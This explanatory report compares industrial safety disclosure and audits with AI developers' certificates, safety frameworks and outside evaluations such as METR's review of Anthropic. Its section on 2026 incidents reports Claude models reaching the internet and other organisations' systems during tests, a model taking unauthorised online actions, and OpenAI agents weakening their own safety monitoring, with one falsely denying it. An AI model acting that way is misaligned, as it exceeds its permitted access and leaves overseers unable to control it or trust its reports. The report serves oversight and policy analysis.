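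EPA's February 2026 proposal would also change the third-party audit provisions. It covers 14 issues and is meant to bring the programme closer to OSHA's process safety standard, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The firm still described it as a proposal on 7 August. OSHA's standard also requires an audit every three years by at least one person who knows the process, but that person can be a site employee.

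## What governance and sustainability reports reveal

Large companies in hazardous industries publish yearly sustainability reports, which people can read even if they cannot see the companies' audits. These reports usually give an injury rate, list the sites' management-system certificates and name the board committee that oversees safety. Rating agencies combine them with news and government records to score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. A report or rating could be more useful than a certificate because it can show how well a company performs, not just that it passed an audit, but this depends largely on what the company counts.

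### The headline figure

The usual headline figure is the recordable incident rate, which is the number of injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid divided by hours worked. In 2026 the American Chemistry Council announced that this rate had reached a record low for the third year running and had fallen by more than 26 per cent since 2017. The release, which the trade magazine BIC printed, also describes Responsible Care companies as five times safer than manufacturing as a whole.

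The press release has one line on process safety, which mentions "continued focus" and strong performance but gives no figure. The Council was not hiding a bad trend, since it reported elsewhere a fall in the most serious leaks. But "five times safer" refers only to injuries, and someone who read only the press release would not learn how often members' plants leak.

### Counting releases by severity

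The oil industry has a standard way to count leaks. Its trade body, the American Petroleum Institute (API), first published Recommended Practice 754 in 2010, after the CSB called for process safety indicators in response to the Texas City explosion. The practice sorts these indicators into four tiers. The top two cover unplanned or uncontrolled releases of any material from a process, even steam or hot water, if the consequences are serious enough. The table gives the main criteria from the API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), and a release counts if it meets any one of them.

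| Consequence of the release | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to an employee or contractor | Death, or an injury requiring days off work | Any other recordable injury |
| Harm to anyone else | Death or hospital admission | No separate criterion |
| Effect on the community | Officially declared evacuation or order to shelter | No separate criterion |
| Direct cost of fire or explosion | $100,000 or more | $2,500 or more |
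| Flammable gas released outdoors within an hour | 500 kg or more | 50 kg or more |
| Flammable gas released indoors within an hour | 50 kg or more | 25 kg or more |

Other substances have their own thresholds. In Tier 1, the lowest is 5 kg, for outdoor releases of the most toxic gases. Discharges from relief valves count only if they exceed the threshold and have a harmful effect, such as reaching a place where they could endanger people.

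If 60 kg of hydrogen escaped inside the imaginary silicones plant within an hour and dispersed without igniting, the release would be a Tier 1 event even though nobody was hurt. A fall from a ladder would count only if it happened during a release or the response to one. Many of the events in these counts could have become explosions, so the counts avoid the main weakness of injury rates.

The Global Reporting Initiative's 2021 standard for oil and gas companies calls for the number of Tier 1 and Tier 2 events. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, which writes for investors, calls for the rates in its 2018 standard for refiners. Guidance from the International Council of Chemical Associations uses a single class of event with almost the same criteria as Tier 2, apart from the quantities released.

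The rate is the number of events divided by total hours worked, multiplied by 200,000 (roughly the hours 100 full-time employees work in a year) or by a million. A company with 12 Tier 1 events in 20 million hours has a rate of 0.12 per 200,000 hours. If it buys packaging plants that add 10 million hours and no Tier 1 events, the rate falls to 0.08, though its refineries are no safer. The American Petroleum Institute chose hours because companies already record them, and considered measures such as throughput less practical.

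Single companies also have few Tier 1 events. A company whose count falls from 25 to 19 can announce a 24 per cent improvement, but chance alone would produce a change at least that large nearly half the time. The API's yearly report gives only combined totals for American refineries, so a neighbour who wants the figure for one refinery depends on its owner to publish it.

Inquiries most often conclude that someone should have acted on the kind of information found in the lower tiers. Tier 3 covers events such as a safety system activating, and Tier 4 covers matters such as overdue inspections. But according to Inspectioneering, a trade journal on equipment inspection, only Tiers 1 and 2 are meant for public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use at individual sites. A company can therefore follow the standard fully without disclosing to the public that it has stopped testing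 its relief valves.

### Do ratings forecast harm?

Rating agencies could fill some of these gaps by gathering evidence that companies leave out. *How Well do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007 working paper, published in a journal in 2009) was one of the first studies to test whether they do. It covered 588 large American companies between 1991 and 2003, using ratings from KLD, the agency that academics used most at the time. KLD gave each company a yes or no on seven environmental "strengths", such as pollution prevention, and seven "concerns", such as regulatory problems.

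The concerns had some predictive value. Among companies of similar size in the same industry, one more concern was associated with a 16.6 per cent chance of a major spill (more than 10,000 gallons of oil or 10,000 pounds of chemicals) two years later, compared with an average of 14.0 per cent. Emissions nearly tripled with each extra concern, and penalties were 69 per cent higher. Much of this was because companies that performed badly in the past tended to keep doing so. After adjustment for past performance, one more concern was associated with 33 per cent higher emissions and a 16.1 per cent chance of a major spill.

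The total number of strengths predicted none of these outcomes. One strength, for well-maintained property and equipment, was associated with fewer major spills, which makes sense if maintenance prevents leaks. However, the researchers tested so many combinations that one such result could easily be due to chance.

Companies' past emissions, available in the government's records, predicted their emissions better than KLD's ratings did. A model using the ratings along with industry, size and year explained 74.5 per cent of the variation in emissions. Replacing the ratings with past emissions raised this to 83.1 per cent, and adding the ratings back raised it only to 83.2 per cent. KLD had also flagged only 53 per cent of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to sales for substantial emissions.

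KLD's total scores did not predict whether regulators had refused a company a hazardous-waste permit or ordered an offshore installation to stop work because of a risk of spills or explosions. This was the outcome closest to process safety, but 98 per cent of the yearly records contained no such event, so the null result is weak evidence.

Later research is less favourable to the ratings. Marshall, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *"E" Ratings and Negative Environmental Performance*, tested environmental ratings from eight agencies between 2002 and 2020 against EPA enforcement, environmental lawsuits and toxic releases. Only three combinations of rating, outcome and forecast period (one or five years) showed the expected link, about as many as chance would produce. The ratings were no better at predicting these outcomes for polluting companies, where investors would most want them to work.

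Large downgrades were more informative. Companies in the worst tenth for rating changes by RepRisk, KLD, Sustainalytics or S&P Trucost were more likely to face enforcement later. But so were companies with the largest upgrades from three of those agencies, so a big change in either direction may partly reflect the attention a company attracts.

The study's negative result may also be unreliable because the eight ratings were practically unrelated. The highest correlation between any two was 0.048, whereas Marshall and colleagues cite earlier work in which seven agencies' overall ESG ratings had an average correlation of 0.45. Environmental scores may agree less than overall scores, but a gap this large could also come from an error in matching ratings to companies, which would hide any real link with later harm.

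*Imitate or Differentiate?*, a study of several competing raters, also found low correlations, and reported that companies with high and low social ratings were equally likely to be involved in later scandals. None of these studies counted explosions or dam collapses, but they give little reason to expect ratings that predict fines poorly to do better with much rarer events.

### How agencies rated BP and Vale

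Raters regarded BP well before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. SAM and PricewaterhouseCoopers' *The Sustainability Yearbook 2010* (2010) reports the results of a questionnaire that SAM, an investment firm, used to choose companies for the Dow Jones Sustainability Indexes. On 31 October 2009, less than six months before the explosion, BP was one of 17 "sustainability leaders" among the 66 oil and gas producers that SAM had assessed. The published industry-specific criteria included occupational health and safety, biodiversity and brand management, but none was named for process safety or major accidents.

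The Dow Jones indexes dropped BP in June 2010, while the well was still leaking, calling the spill an "extraordinary event" (Rudolf, 2010, *Ejecting BP and Anointing Halliburton*, a New York Times blog post). Halliburton, which had cemented the well, joined the indexes that September. The Independent's *Climate groups call on FTSE to remove BP from ethical stock market indices* reports that FTSE4Good, a rival index, waited for its regular September review because it had never removed a company between reviews. When it removed BP, it cited the spill, BP's response and the company's "history of similar incidents", according to domain-b's *BP excluded from FTSE4Good ethical index*. Much of that history, including Texas City, was already public while BP was in the index.

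Raters disagreed about Vale before its Brumadinho dam collapsed. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark said in a statement that it had placed Vale in the "higher performance bands" of its 2018 ranking and withdrew the score after the collapse. MSCI, a large rating agency, had given Vale a B, the second-lowest of its seven grades, and cut it to CCC five days after the collapse. Its explanation mentions continuing liabilities from the 2015 Samarco disaster, in which another dam failed at a company Vale part-owned.

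MSCI therefore performed better here than the benchmark. However, its rating measures how well a company can withstand ESG risks compared with others in its industry, not the danger to people living below a dam. These two cases also cannot show how well ratings predict disasters in general, and the other 16 oil and gas leaders had no spill comparable to BP's that year.

The human rights benchmark has since added a special process for companies involved in catastrophic events, which examines whether the company has investigated the causes, acted to prevent a repetition and compensated victims. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Vale CHRB scorecard 2023* (2023) caps Vale's score at 75 per cent under this process. The cap addresses the problem of high scores after a disaster, but it cannot provide advance warning because it applies only once a disaster has happened.

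### Boards and executive pay

Sustainability reports also describe which senior leaders are responsible for safety. In its *Guiding Principles for Chemical Accident Prevention, Preparedness and Response*, the OECD recommends that senior leaders understand the hazards at their sites and the layers of protection between each hazard and an accident. It also recommends that they monitor process safety indicators and near misses, check that managers promptly correct problems found in audits, and personally take part in assessing how proposed budget cuts would affect process safety.

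The OECD's earlier guidance for senior leaders turned this into eight questions to ask themselves, including whether they seek out bad news as well as good. That question would have been useful to Esso's board before the Longford explosion, but BP's executives already had the bad news about Texas City and did too little about it.

Outsiders can rarely tell from a sustainability report how well a board oversees major hazards. The report may record that a safety committee met six times, but not whether the committee learned that a hazard study was three years late. BP had a board committee for safety, ethics and the environment before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, so having such a committee does not guarantee that a company will prevent a severe failure.

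There is little good evidence on whether such committees, or executive pay tied to safety, are associated with fewer major accidents. A simple comparison could easily mislead, because companies may set up a committee or change their bonuses after a disaster. Airlines may be the best industry to study, since Khadivar and colleagues have already linked their accident records to data on corporate governance.

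The OECD lists financial incentives for good safety performance among the signs of a committed management. But an incentive rewards whatever the company measures. In its 2011 proxy statement to shareholders, Transocean described 2010, the year 11 people died on the Deepwater Horizon, as its best ever for safety, judged by its incident rates. Those rates counted towards its executives' bonuses.

The chief executive of AkzoNobel, a Dutch chemical company, told SAM and PricewaterhouseCoopers that half of its executives' long-term incentive scheme depended instead on an outside rating, the company's ranking in the Dow Jones index. An outside rating makes it harder for managers to choose a flattering measure, but this one also ties their pay to an assessment that had counted BP among its leaders.

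### Disclosure as a source of pressure

Defenders of disclosure can accept all this and reply that forecasting is not its main purpose. Companies that have to publish a bad figure may improve it to avoid embarrassment or losing investors. Ratings can lead investors to sell. Chatterji and colleagues report that the pension fund TIAA-CREF sold more than 50 million Coca-Cola shares after KLD dropped the company from one of its indexes in 2006 over labour and environmental concerns. They know of no evidence, however, that investors can reward good behaviour by changing what it costs companies to raise money.

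If disclosure works this way, it could make ratings look worse at forecasting than they are. For example, if an agency correctly identified ten dangerous companies and all ten responded by fixing their plants, their low ratings would not predict failures. This may explain some of the weak results, but KLD's concerns were still associated with more pollution and spills later, so any improvement was too small to cancel out the original differences between companies.

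Companies may also respond to trouble by doing good elsewhere. Kotchen and Moon (2011), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, followed nearly 3,000 listed companies over 15 years and found that those that did more harm also did more good, apparently to compensate. If so, this would help explain why KLD's strengths predicted so little.

The case for disclosure is strongest when the published figure measures the danger itself, as the pollution readings in Gujarat did and BP's injury rates did not. Publishing Tier 1 events should put pressure on companies to prevent leaks, though it may also tempt them to estimate a 55 kg indoor release at 45 kg to keep it below the Tier 1 threshold. Disclosure can therefore be valuable even if it predicts failures poorly, provided the figures measure the danger and someone checks them.

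### A report that would inform the neighbours

A report would have to describe individual sites to be useful for judging catastrophic risk, because one dangerous plant among 20 good ones can go unnoticed in a company-wide average. The table shows what the imaginary silicones plant might publish.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Worst credible accident | Hydrogen explosion in the mixing hall, where up to 12 people work |
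| Critical controls | 50, of which 46 passed their latest test |
| Overdue tests | 3, the oldest by seven months |
| Releases in the past five years | 1 Tier 1 event and 4 Tier 2 events |
| Times a critical control had to act | 2 in the past year |
| Serious audit findings still open after six months | 5, one of them about ventilation in the mixing hall |
| Outside checks | Inspectors chosen by the regulator repeated 10 tests without notice |
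| Certificates | ISO 45001, covering the whole site |

Most of these figures already exist in maintenance systems and audit reports, so collecting them should cost little. Companies would have more serious objections to publishing them. A list of failed controls could help a saboteur or a plaintiff's lawyer, and managers who expect a figure to be made public may discourage staff from recording it. Publishing totals without naming the failed controls would reduce the first risk, and the unannounced tests would make false records easier to catch.

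The first row is the hardest to check, because a plant that had overlooked the hydrogen hazard would name a lesser accident as its worst. Readers would also need the same figures from other plants to know whether three overdue tests are unusual for the industry.

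## What AI developers' certificates, safety frameworks and audits attest

AI developers, like chemical companies, publish certificates, policies and outside reviews, and the failures that worry people most are also rare and severe. An AI model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, might help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems its developer never meant it to reach, or escape human control. In December 2026, outsiders can judge how well a developer controls these dangers from its management-system certificates, its frontier safety framework (a published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them) and the work of outside evaluators. Much of the public detail, on failures as well as safeguards, concerns Anthropic, the developer of Claude, because it publishes regular risk reports and lets outsiders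 review them.

### A certificate for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the plan-do-check-act cycle to AI. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says the standard sets requirements for an AI management system and is meant for organisations that provide or use AI. The organisation must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess both the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people and society. An annex lists controls on matters such as data and documentation. The organisation decides which apply and must justify any it leaves out.

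Like ISO 14001 and ISO 45001, the standard does not set a required level of performance. It does not name dangerous capabilities, set scores that a model must stay below, or require the certifier to test a model. An auditor can ask whether the developer has a procedure for dangerous-capability tests, who reviews the results, and whether the latest model went through the procedure. The records may be complete even if the tests are too easy to reveal the danger.

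Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, an accredited certifier. Anthropic (2025) called it independent validation of a comprehensive framework for managing AI risks, including "rigorous testing and monitoring". The announcement does not name the products or activities the certificate covers, though Anthropic makes the certificate available online.

Other companies' certificates cover particular products. Microsoft has certified its office assistants (Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat), Security Copilot, and Azure AI Foundry Models, through which customers use AI models. The AWS certificate covers a list of cloud services. A customer choosing one of these products learns something from its certificate, but the certificate may not cover a more powerful, unreleased model that the developer uses only for its own research.

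It is unclear whether OpenAI holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification. StackPosture, a website that tracks companies' certificates, recorded the standard on OpenAI's trust portal in June 2026. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists only three audit programmes for its enterprise products, two on information security and one on privacy.

### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

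Frontier safety frameworks deal directly with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

The developer first describes a dangerous capability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training serious help in making a known biological weapon. It then tests new models for signs of that capability, for example by setting them problems from the relevant laboratory work. If a model has the capability, or the developer cannot rule it out, the developer applies stronger safeguards before release.

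Anthropic's (2026) public record of changes to the policy describes the company's planned safeguards against misuse. Anthropic would restrict who could use a model, and automatic filters called classifiers would screen requests and answers in real time. Slower monitoring would look for misuse the filters had missed, and a response team would deal with new ways of getting round them. Separate security controls would protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the other safeguards.

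A low test score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for disclosing them, but leaving out those techniques could have made a model look less capable than it was.

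Tests can also become too easy. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's account, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had "saturated", meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic then has to rely more on judgement. The same account reports that Anthropic revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons because it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. During that time, a reader of the framework would have thought the safeguard was complete.

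### The end of the promise to pause

Under its original framework, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others went ahead, it would fall behind less careful developers and lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.

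A footnote weakened the old commitment by allowing Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund considered a pause unlikely even before the change, and would rather a company be honest about its limits than make promises it won't keep. They still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn much more attention than publishing an unfavourable report.

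Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing safeguards for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It now only recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger security, able to stop a state from stealing model weights. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "no hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months, in which it explains why it decided to continue.

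The thresholds changed as well. One of the old ones was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but said that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later the new policy removed the threshold. The remaining threshold for AI research, which is AI that can compress two years of progress into one, is much higher.

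Anthropic reduced the duties that come with crossing a threshold because very burdensome duties give a company an incentive to decide that it has not crossed one. The change should make Anthropic's declarations more honest, but each declaration now leads to less action. At the new research threshold, Anthropic commits only to pursuing the relevant goals on its roadmap.

Anthropic makes most of these decisions itself. It sets the thresholds, runs many of the tests and decides what to leave out of its public reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent interests other than the shareholders', must both approve the report if a decision to proceed relies partly on how much risk Anthropic adds to what its competitors already create. Since April the Trust has also been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewer.

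A company can pause development even if its safety framework doesn't promise that it will. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. However, outsiders could not have predicted this delay from the company's framework and cannot count on another.

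### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Outside examinations of AI developers differ greatly in what they cover. Some evaluators test a model for a particular capability, while others review the company's reasoning about risk. Anthropic's framework also calls for a yearly outside check of whether the company followed its main procedural commitments. That check resembles a management-system audit, and a company that followed every procedure could pass it even if its tests were poor.

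In October 2026 Anthropic announced new terms for evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests go wrong, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio | Limited reviews | Needs Anthropic's approval |
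| Middle | More information | No approval needed |
| Highest, so far only METR | Similar to an employee's, with some exclusions | No veto, but Anthropic can remove information in defined categories |

METR is a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools, but withheld customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for its work, though they give it free use of their models, partly for its own research. Taking no payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for access.

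METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the exercise as "not designed to provide robust accountability".

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most detailed published review concerned a single claim in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic said that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development was low, and that its models had not crossed the threshold of two years' progress in one year. Such acceleration matters for safety because it leaves a developer less time to check each new model before that model helps to build the next.

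METR worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It received a private version of the report, test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of its access, which also included about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the new arrangement for evaluators.

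In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had by mid-July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, and said the public report overall understated how much progress was accelerating.

The published estimates show how hard the threshold is to apply. They compare the recent speed of progress with the speed before October 2025. The table includes Rodriguez's figures from *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the review.

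| Source of the estimate | Speed compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private figures | 1.97 times |
| Test scores, including unreleased models, October | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, October | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| The philosopher Toby Ord's reading of the test scores | About 1.4 times |

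"Less than 2 times" correctly describes 1.97, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. The interval for the test scores also extends well below and above 2, so the scores alone could not establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The tests also use tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower or faster.

Ord's lower figure comes from treating one large model, Mythos, as a one-off jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic had allowed METR to publish, but not METR's main reason for its conclusion. He may be right, but outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they can examine only the weaker evidence.

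METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on the acceleration. In the public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including much of the analysis of what might slow progress down. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it supports the same redactions as the commercial one. METR could say that Anthropic had removed evidence and that METR's conclusions depended on it.

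According to Rodriguez, Anthropic stated after the review, in a filing for its initial public offering, that it had crossed the threshold and was evaluating the implications. This somewhat supports the argument that a company will declare a crossing more readily when doing so has fewer consequences, although METR's findings and the law on share offerings must also have encouraged Anthropic to be frank.

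Not every METR review has this depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another part of the same risk report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Anyone relying on such a review needs to check what the reviewers saw, just as the reader of a certificate needs to check its scope.

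METR does publish disagreements, which gives outsiders some reason to believe it when it agrees with Anthropic. In May 2026, for example, it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). Neither this review nor the November one tested whether the classifiers against biological weapons worked or whether a model could escape its test environment.

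### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls on their most advanced models and to have an internal team check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and an independent board committee oversee the results. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways.

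The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it appoints no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. So two companies could both report a successful audit even if their audits differed as much as METR's two reviews of the same risk report.

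The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. The auditors will therefore start work before the minimum standards are due.

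The accord sets a better test than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because the auditor has to assess whether the controls work as intended. But the auditors report to the board committee, and each company decides how much to tell the public.

### Audit and disclosure duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more disclosure than the accord, but not much more auditing. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. When they release a new model, they must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing its risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law does not require them to hire an outside auditor.

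New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code calls for safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office. It also calls for independent outside evaluation of the models, with some exceptions, so it comes closest of the three to requiring an audit.

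A legal duty to follow a published framework can encourage a company to publish a less demanding one. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, alongside the RSP. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, calls the compliance framework weaker than the RSP and objects that it contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The compliance framework is therefore the better guide to what a regulator could enforce, although the RSP is much better known.

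### Three incidents from 2026

Several developers disclosed failures in 2026. Like the disaster inquiries, these cases show whether the assurance in place at the time covered what failed, but not how often such failures happen.

**Claude's access to outside systems.** On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and other organisations' systems during security tests. It later reported a fourth. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic blamed the first three on a misconfigured test environment run by a third party. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment, block them and alert a human.

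Anthropic had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a safety framework (the RSP) and a programme of outside tests, but the failure happened during testing. Certification did not require an auditor to test the barrier between the model and the internet, and version 3.0 of the RSP had removed references to cyber operations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks after the disclosure, does discuss isolating models during training and testing, as part of its argument about misaligned models. Checking for internet access from inside the test environment would probably have revealed the fault.

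Correct configuration would not have solved the whole problem. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic told Congress that its own incidents were best understood as a result of misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked back that statement, according to Calvin's list.

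On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless persistence with a task but had no satisfying explanation.

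The certificates in OpenAI's compliance list cover the security and privacy of the products it sells, not whether its own agents can switch off the monitoring meant to catch them. The White House Accord addresses this failure directly by calling for an outside evaluator to assess whether monitoring works. OpenAI had signed the accord three weeks before the disclosure but had until the end of the year to hire an evaluator.

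**The intrusion at Anthropic.** In October the security company Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. The intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken its rules for reporting security flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

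The security commitments in Anthropic's framework are mainly meant to prevent the theft of model weights. The intruders did not get any weights, so the incident is not evidence that those commitments failed. The salary records and customer details were in systems outside the framework's main focus, so anyone who had read it as a description of the company's overall security would have expected too much of it.

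## How far the industrial evidence applies to AI developers

Nobody appears to have tested whether AI developers' certificates, safety frameworks or outside audits predict how often they fail. The nearest evidence comes from industry, and applying it to AI requires an argument by analogy:

- Most AI assurance, like management-system certification, checks whether a company has procedures and follows them.
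- The failures that matter most are rare and severe.
- The developer chooses and pays the examiner.
- Outsiders should therefore not treat a certificate or a favourable audit as good evidence that a developer is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion covers only what outsiders can infer from certification, not whether audits prevent harm. Most industrial studies covered too few major accidents to show whether certification prevents them, so they cannot show that AI audits are useless.

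### Procedures, rare failures and paid examiners

AI laws and certificates mostly check procedures. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), nearly all Western AI regulation up to then, voluntary or compulsory, called for companies to assess their own risks and plan how to manage them. A developer that overlooks a danger can still comply with such rules, just as a silicones plant can get a certificate without listing hydrogen as a hazard.

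Outside evaluators, however, mostly test models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that assessments paid little attention to companies' governance or safety culture. Most of the tests measured what a model could do, which is like measuring how much hydrogen a plant holds, and tests of safeguards were less common. Outsiders may therefore know a good deal about a developer's hazards and procedures but little about whether its critical controls work.

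No known AI failure has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that safety frameworks describe, so the failures of concern are rare. Smaller failures are common, and Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent in one public database. As with industrial injuries, whether they warn of a catastrophe depends on their causes. Claude's reaching outside systems during security tests was like a gas leak, because the same weakness could contribute to a disaster. Another entry in the database, an invented citation in a book, is more like a sprained ankle, which reveals little about the risk of disaster.

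Misuse also differs from an industrial accident because attackers look for the weakest safeguard and share what they find, while a physical hazard such as corrosion doesn't adapt to safeguards. A developer's record against last year's attackers may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it will stop next year's.

The claim about payment is only partly true, because evaluators are funded by a mixture of charitable donations and developers' fees. But all of them need access, which a developer can refuse next time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this could make evaluators soften their conclusions. This bias is plausible but unmeasured, since the Gujarat experiment changed who chose and paid auditors but didn't change who controlled their access. The auditors that companies are hiring under the White House Accord will be closer to the usual arrangement in Gujarat, where companies chose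 and paid their own auditors.

### Too few developers to compare

Researchers studying AI have too few companies to compare, in addition to the shortage of accidents that limited industrial research. Suppose six of the 12 developers with published safety frameworks had rigorous outside audits and six did not. If none of the audited companies caused a catastrophe, at least five of the six unaudited ones would have to cause one for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

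A clean record would be weak evidence too. If all 12 companies went three years without a catastrophe, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the risk at about 8 per cent per company per year. Nobody will be able to judge AI audits by comparing accident rates, so any judgement has to rest on whether auditors find real faults and whether developers fix them.

### Audits that go out of date

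An ISO certificate lasts three years, but Brundage and colleagues think some findings about an AI system could become misleading within days or weeks. This can happen without the release of a new model, for example if the developer gives an existing one access to a new tool, relaxes a filter, or sends some users' requests to a different model. By the time METR finished its review of Anthropic in late October, the models it judged to pose a low risk were more than three months old.

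This weakens tests of models more than audits of organisations, because a company's governance and safety culture usually change more slowly than its products. That is a reason to keep some kind of management-system audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and using automated tools to monitor fast-changing settings continuously. Each finding would list the conditions it depended on and lapse when they changed.

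### Failures that nobody knows how to list

Engineers understood how a distillation column could flood long before the Texas City explosion. At Longford, a hazard study would have required a team to consider what would happen if a vessel became too cold. AI developers have no comparably complete list of questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and reports little agreement on the main risks or how they might arise.

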